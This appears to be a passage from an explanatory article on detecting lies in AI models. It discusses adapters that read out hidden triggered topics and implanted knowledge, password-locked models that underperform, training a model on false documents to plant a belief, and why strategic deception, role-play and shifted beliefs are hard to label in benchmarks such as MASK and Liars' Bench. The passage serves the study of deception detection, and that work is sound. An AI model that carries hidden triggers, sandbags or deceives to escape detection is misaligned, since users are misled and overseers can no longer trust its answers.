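A test of the weights doesn't depend on what the model is doing at the time. Retraining on related facts, or asking again with the source passage, can show that a model stored an answer it never gave. This is the right test for finding out what a model could do, such as whether it still holds dangerous knowledge or whether a poor exam result reflects its real ability. Used as a lie detector, it labels the 250 cases where recall failed as lies, because it doesn't measure what happened in the model as it answered.

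Most tests for stored facts also need a list of facts to look for. Researchers have begun to avoid this by training models to describe what a change in their weights has taught them. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made thousands of copies of a model, each altered in a known way. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that any altered copy with the adapter attached would describe its own change. After training, they attached the adapter to new altered copies.

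In one experiment, each copy had a hidden topic, such as basketball, that it mentioned only when the user's message began with a secret code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others, with another model scoring the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3 4B, copies asked what topic they had been trained on scored 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. In another experiment, the copies had learned from 100 news stories that expanded on one headline but never included it. With the adapter, they could state the headline, scoring 4.22.

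Each adapter worked only for the kind of change it was trained on. The one for topics scored 1.25 on headlines, and the one for headlines scored 1.22 on topics. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 codes right for any of the five models. They suspect that a model can more easily produce a variant of a behaviour it has learned than work backwards to the input that triggers it. The reversal curse is similar, since a model may be able to use a stored link in only one direction. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains one adapter on models with a wider range of behaviours, including models that answer mathematics questions correctly only when given a password.

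This method reads the weights only indirectly. The adapter changes the forward pass, and the description comes from the resulting activations. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the method teaches a model to interpret its weights or its activations. The adapter could also just be a very good way of prompting recall. If so, the distinction between reading the weights and asking the neutral question is less clear than in the invented example.

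Weight differences could be most useful for a model that has learned a falsehood. Suppose a developer trains a model on documents that place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and the model believes them. When it tells a user "Berlin", even a perfect detector on its activations finds no conflict, because its neutral answer is also "Berlin". A test for stored facts might recover "Paris" from the old weights and misclassify the sincere answer as a lie. Only a description of the weight change could show that someone had taught the model something about the Eiffel Tower, and a person would still have to check whether it was true.

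Asking the model to judge its own sources probably won't help. *Believe It or Not* had models rate how artificial the invented training documents looked. The original model rated most of them as highly artificial, often nearly as much as documents with an explicit warning. Models trained on the documents rated the ones about their own false fact as more realistic.

### The missing ground truth

All these comparisons need cases where researchers know whether the model lied. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such cases are what the field lacks most. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something, and identify three obstacles to labelling it.

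Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A stick insect deceives birds without any plan, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it outside before. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a view of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog. Researchers could test for this by changing what the other person seems to believe and watching whether the behaviour changes, but they would have to do so for each kind of case.

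Role-play is another obstacle. In one MASK case, the model plays a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own rigid posture and steady voice, then assured the president that everything was secure. MASK's rules count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model was writing fiction. When they asked several models whether MASK's system prompts were likely to occur in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly answered no.

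A prompt may also change what the model believes, so we can't rely on its earlier answers to infer its current beliefs. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini was very hard to talk out of this claim, even when told to stop role-playing, an instruction that almost always worked in the MASK cases. It gave up the claim more easily when the prompt had told it to "pretend" to be Qwen. They conclude that Gemini had probably come to believe what it said. This is evidence against any labelling method that takes a belief from one conversation and assumes the model holds it in another, as MASK, the default-belief standard and parts of Liars' Bench all do.

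Detecting only statements that the model knows to be false is simpler than detecting deception, but someone still has to establish what the model knows at the time. In a footnote, Smith and colleagues ask whether a model that would readily admit that a scene is fictional already believes this before anyone raises the matter. This is Audi's distinction between a belief and a disposition to believe, and the correct label depends on which of the two the model has.

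Cooney and colleagues describe the problem as circular. To prove that a model organism is lying, its makers have to show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. Their tests can therefore include only lies that some method can already reveal. Even simple labels can be wrong. They had a model without the usual refusals check the cases in Liars' Bench where a model under pressure chooses a different answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, the checking model disagreed with the official answer in 34 per cent of replies marked as lies and 13 per cent of those marked as honest. If the official answer was wrong, a reply marked as a lie may have been an honest attempt.

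These tests include almost no failures of recall like the 250 in the invented example. For their prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues also discarded questions that the assistant got wrong. Both reasonably wanted cases where the model demonstrably had the fact. But this means that nearly every honest reply in their data is true and nearly every lie is false, so a detector of falsehoods and a detector of lies would get almost the same score.

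The false alarm rate has the same gap. If the corrected Apollo figures held for the invented example, the probe would flag about 110 of the 150 lies and 8 or 9 of the other 850 answers. But the 1 per cent rate was measured on ordinary replies to everyday requests, not on honest mistakes about facts the model has stored. Researchers could measure the missing rate by teaching a model invented facts in one direction, asking for them in the other, and checking how often a detector flags the wrong answers as lies.
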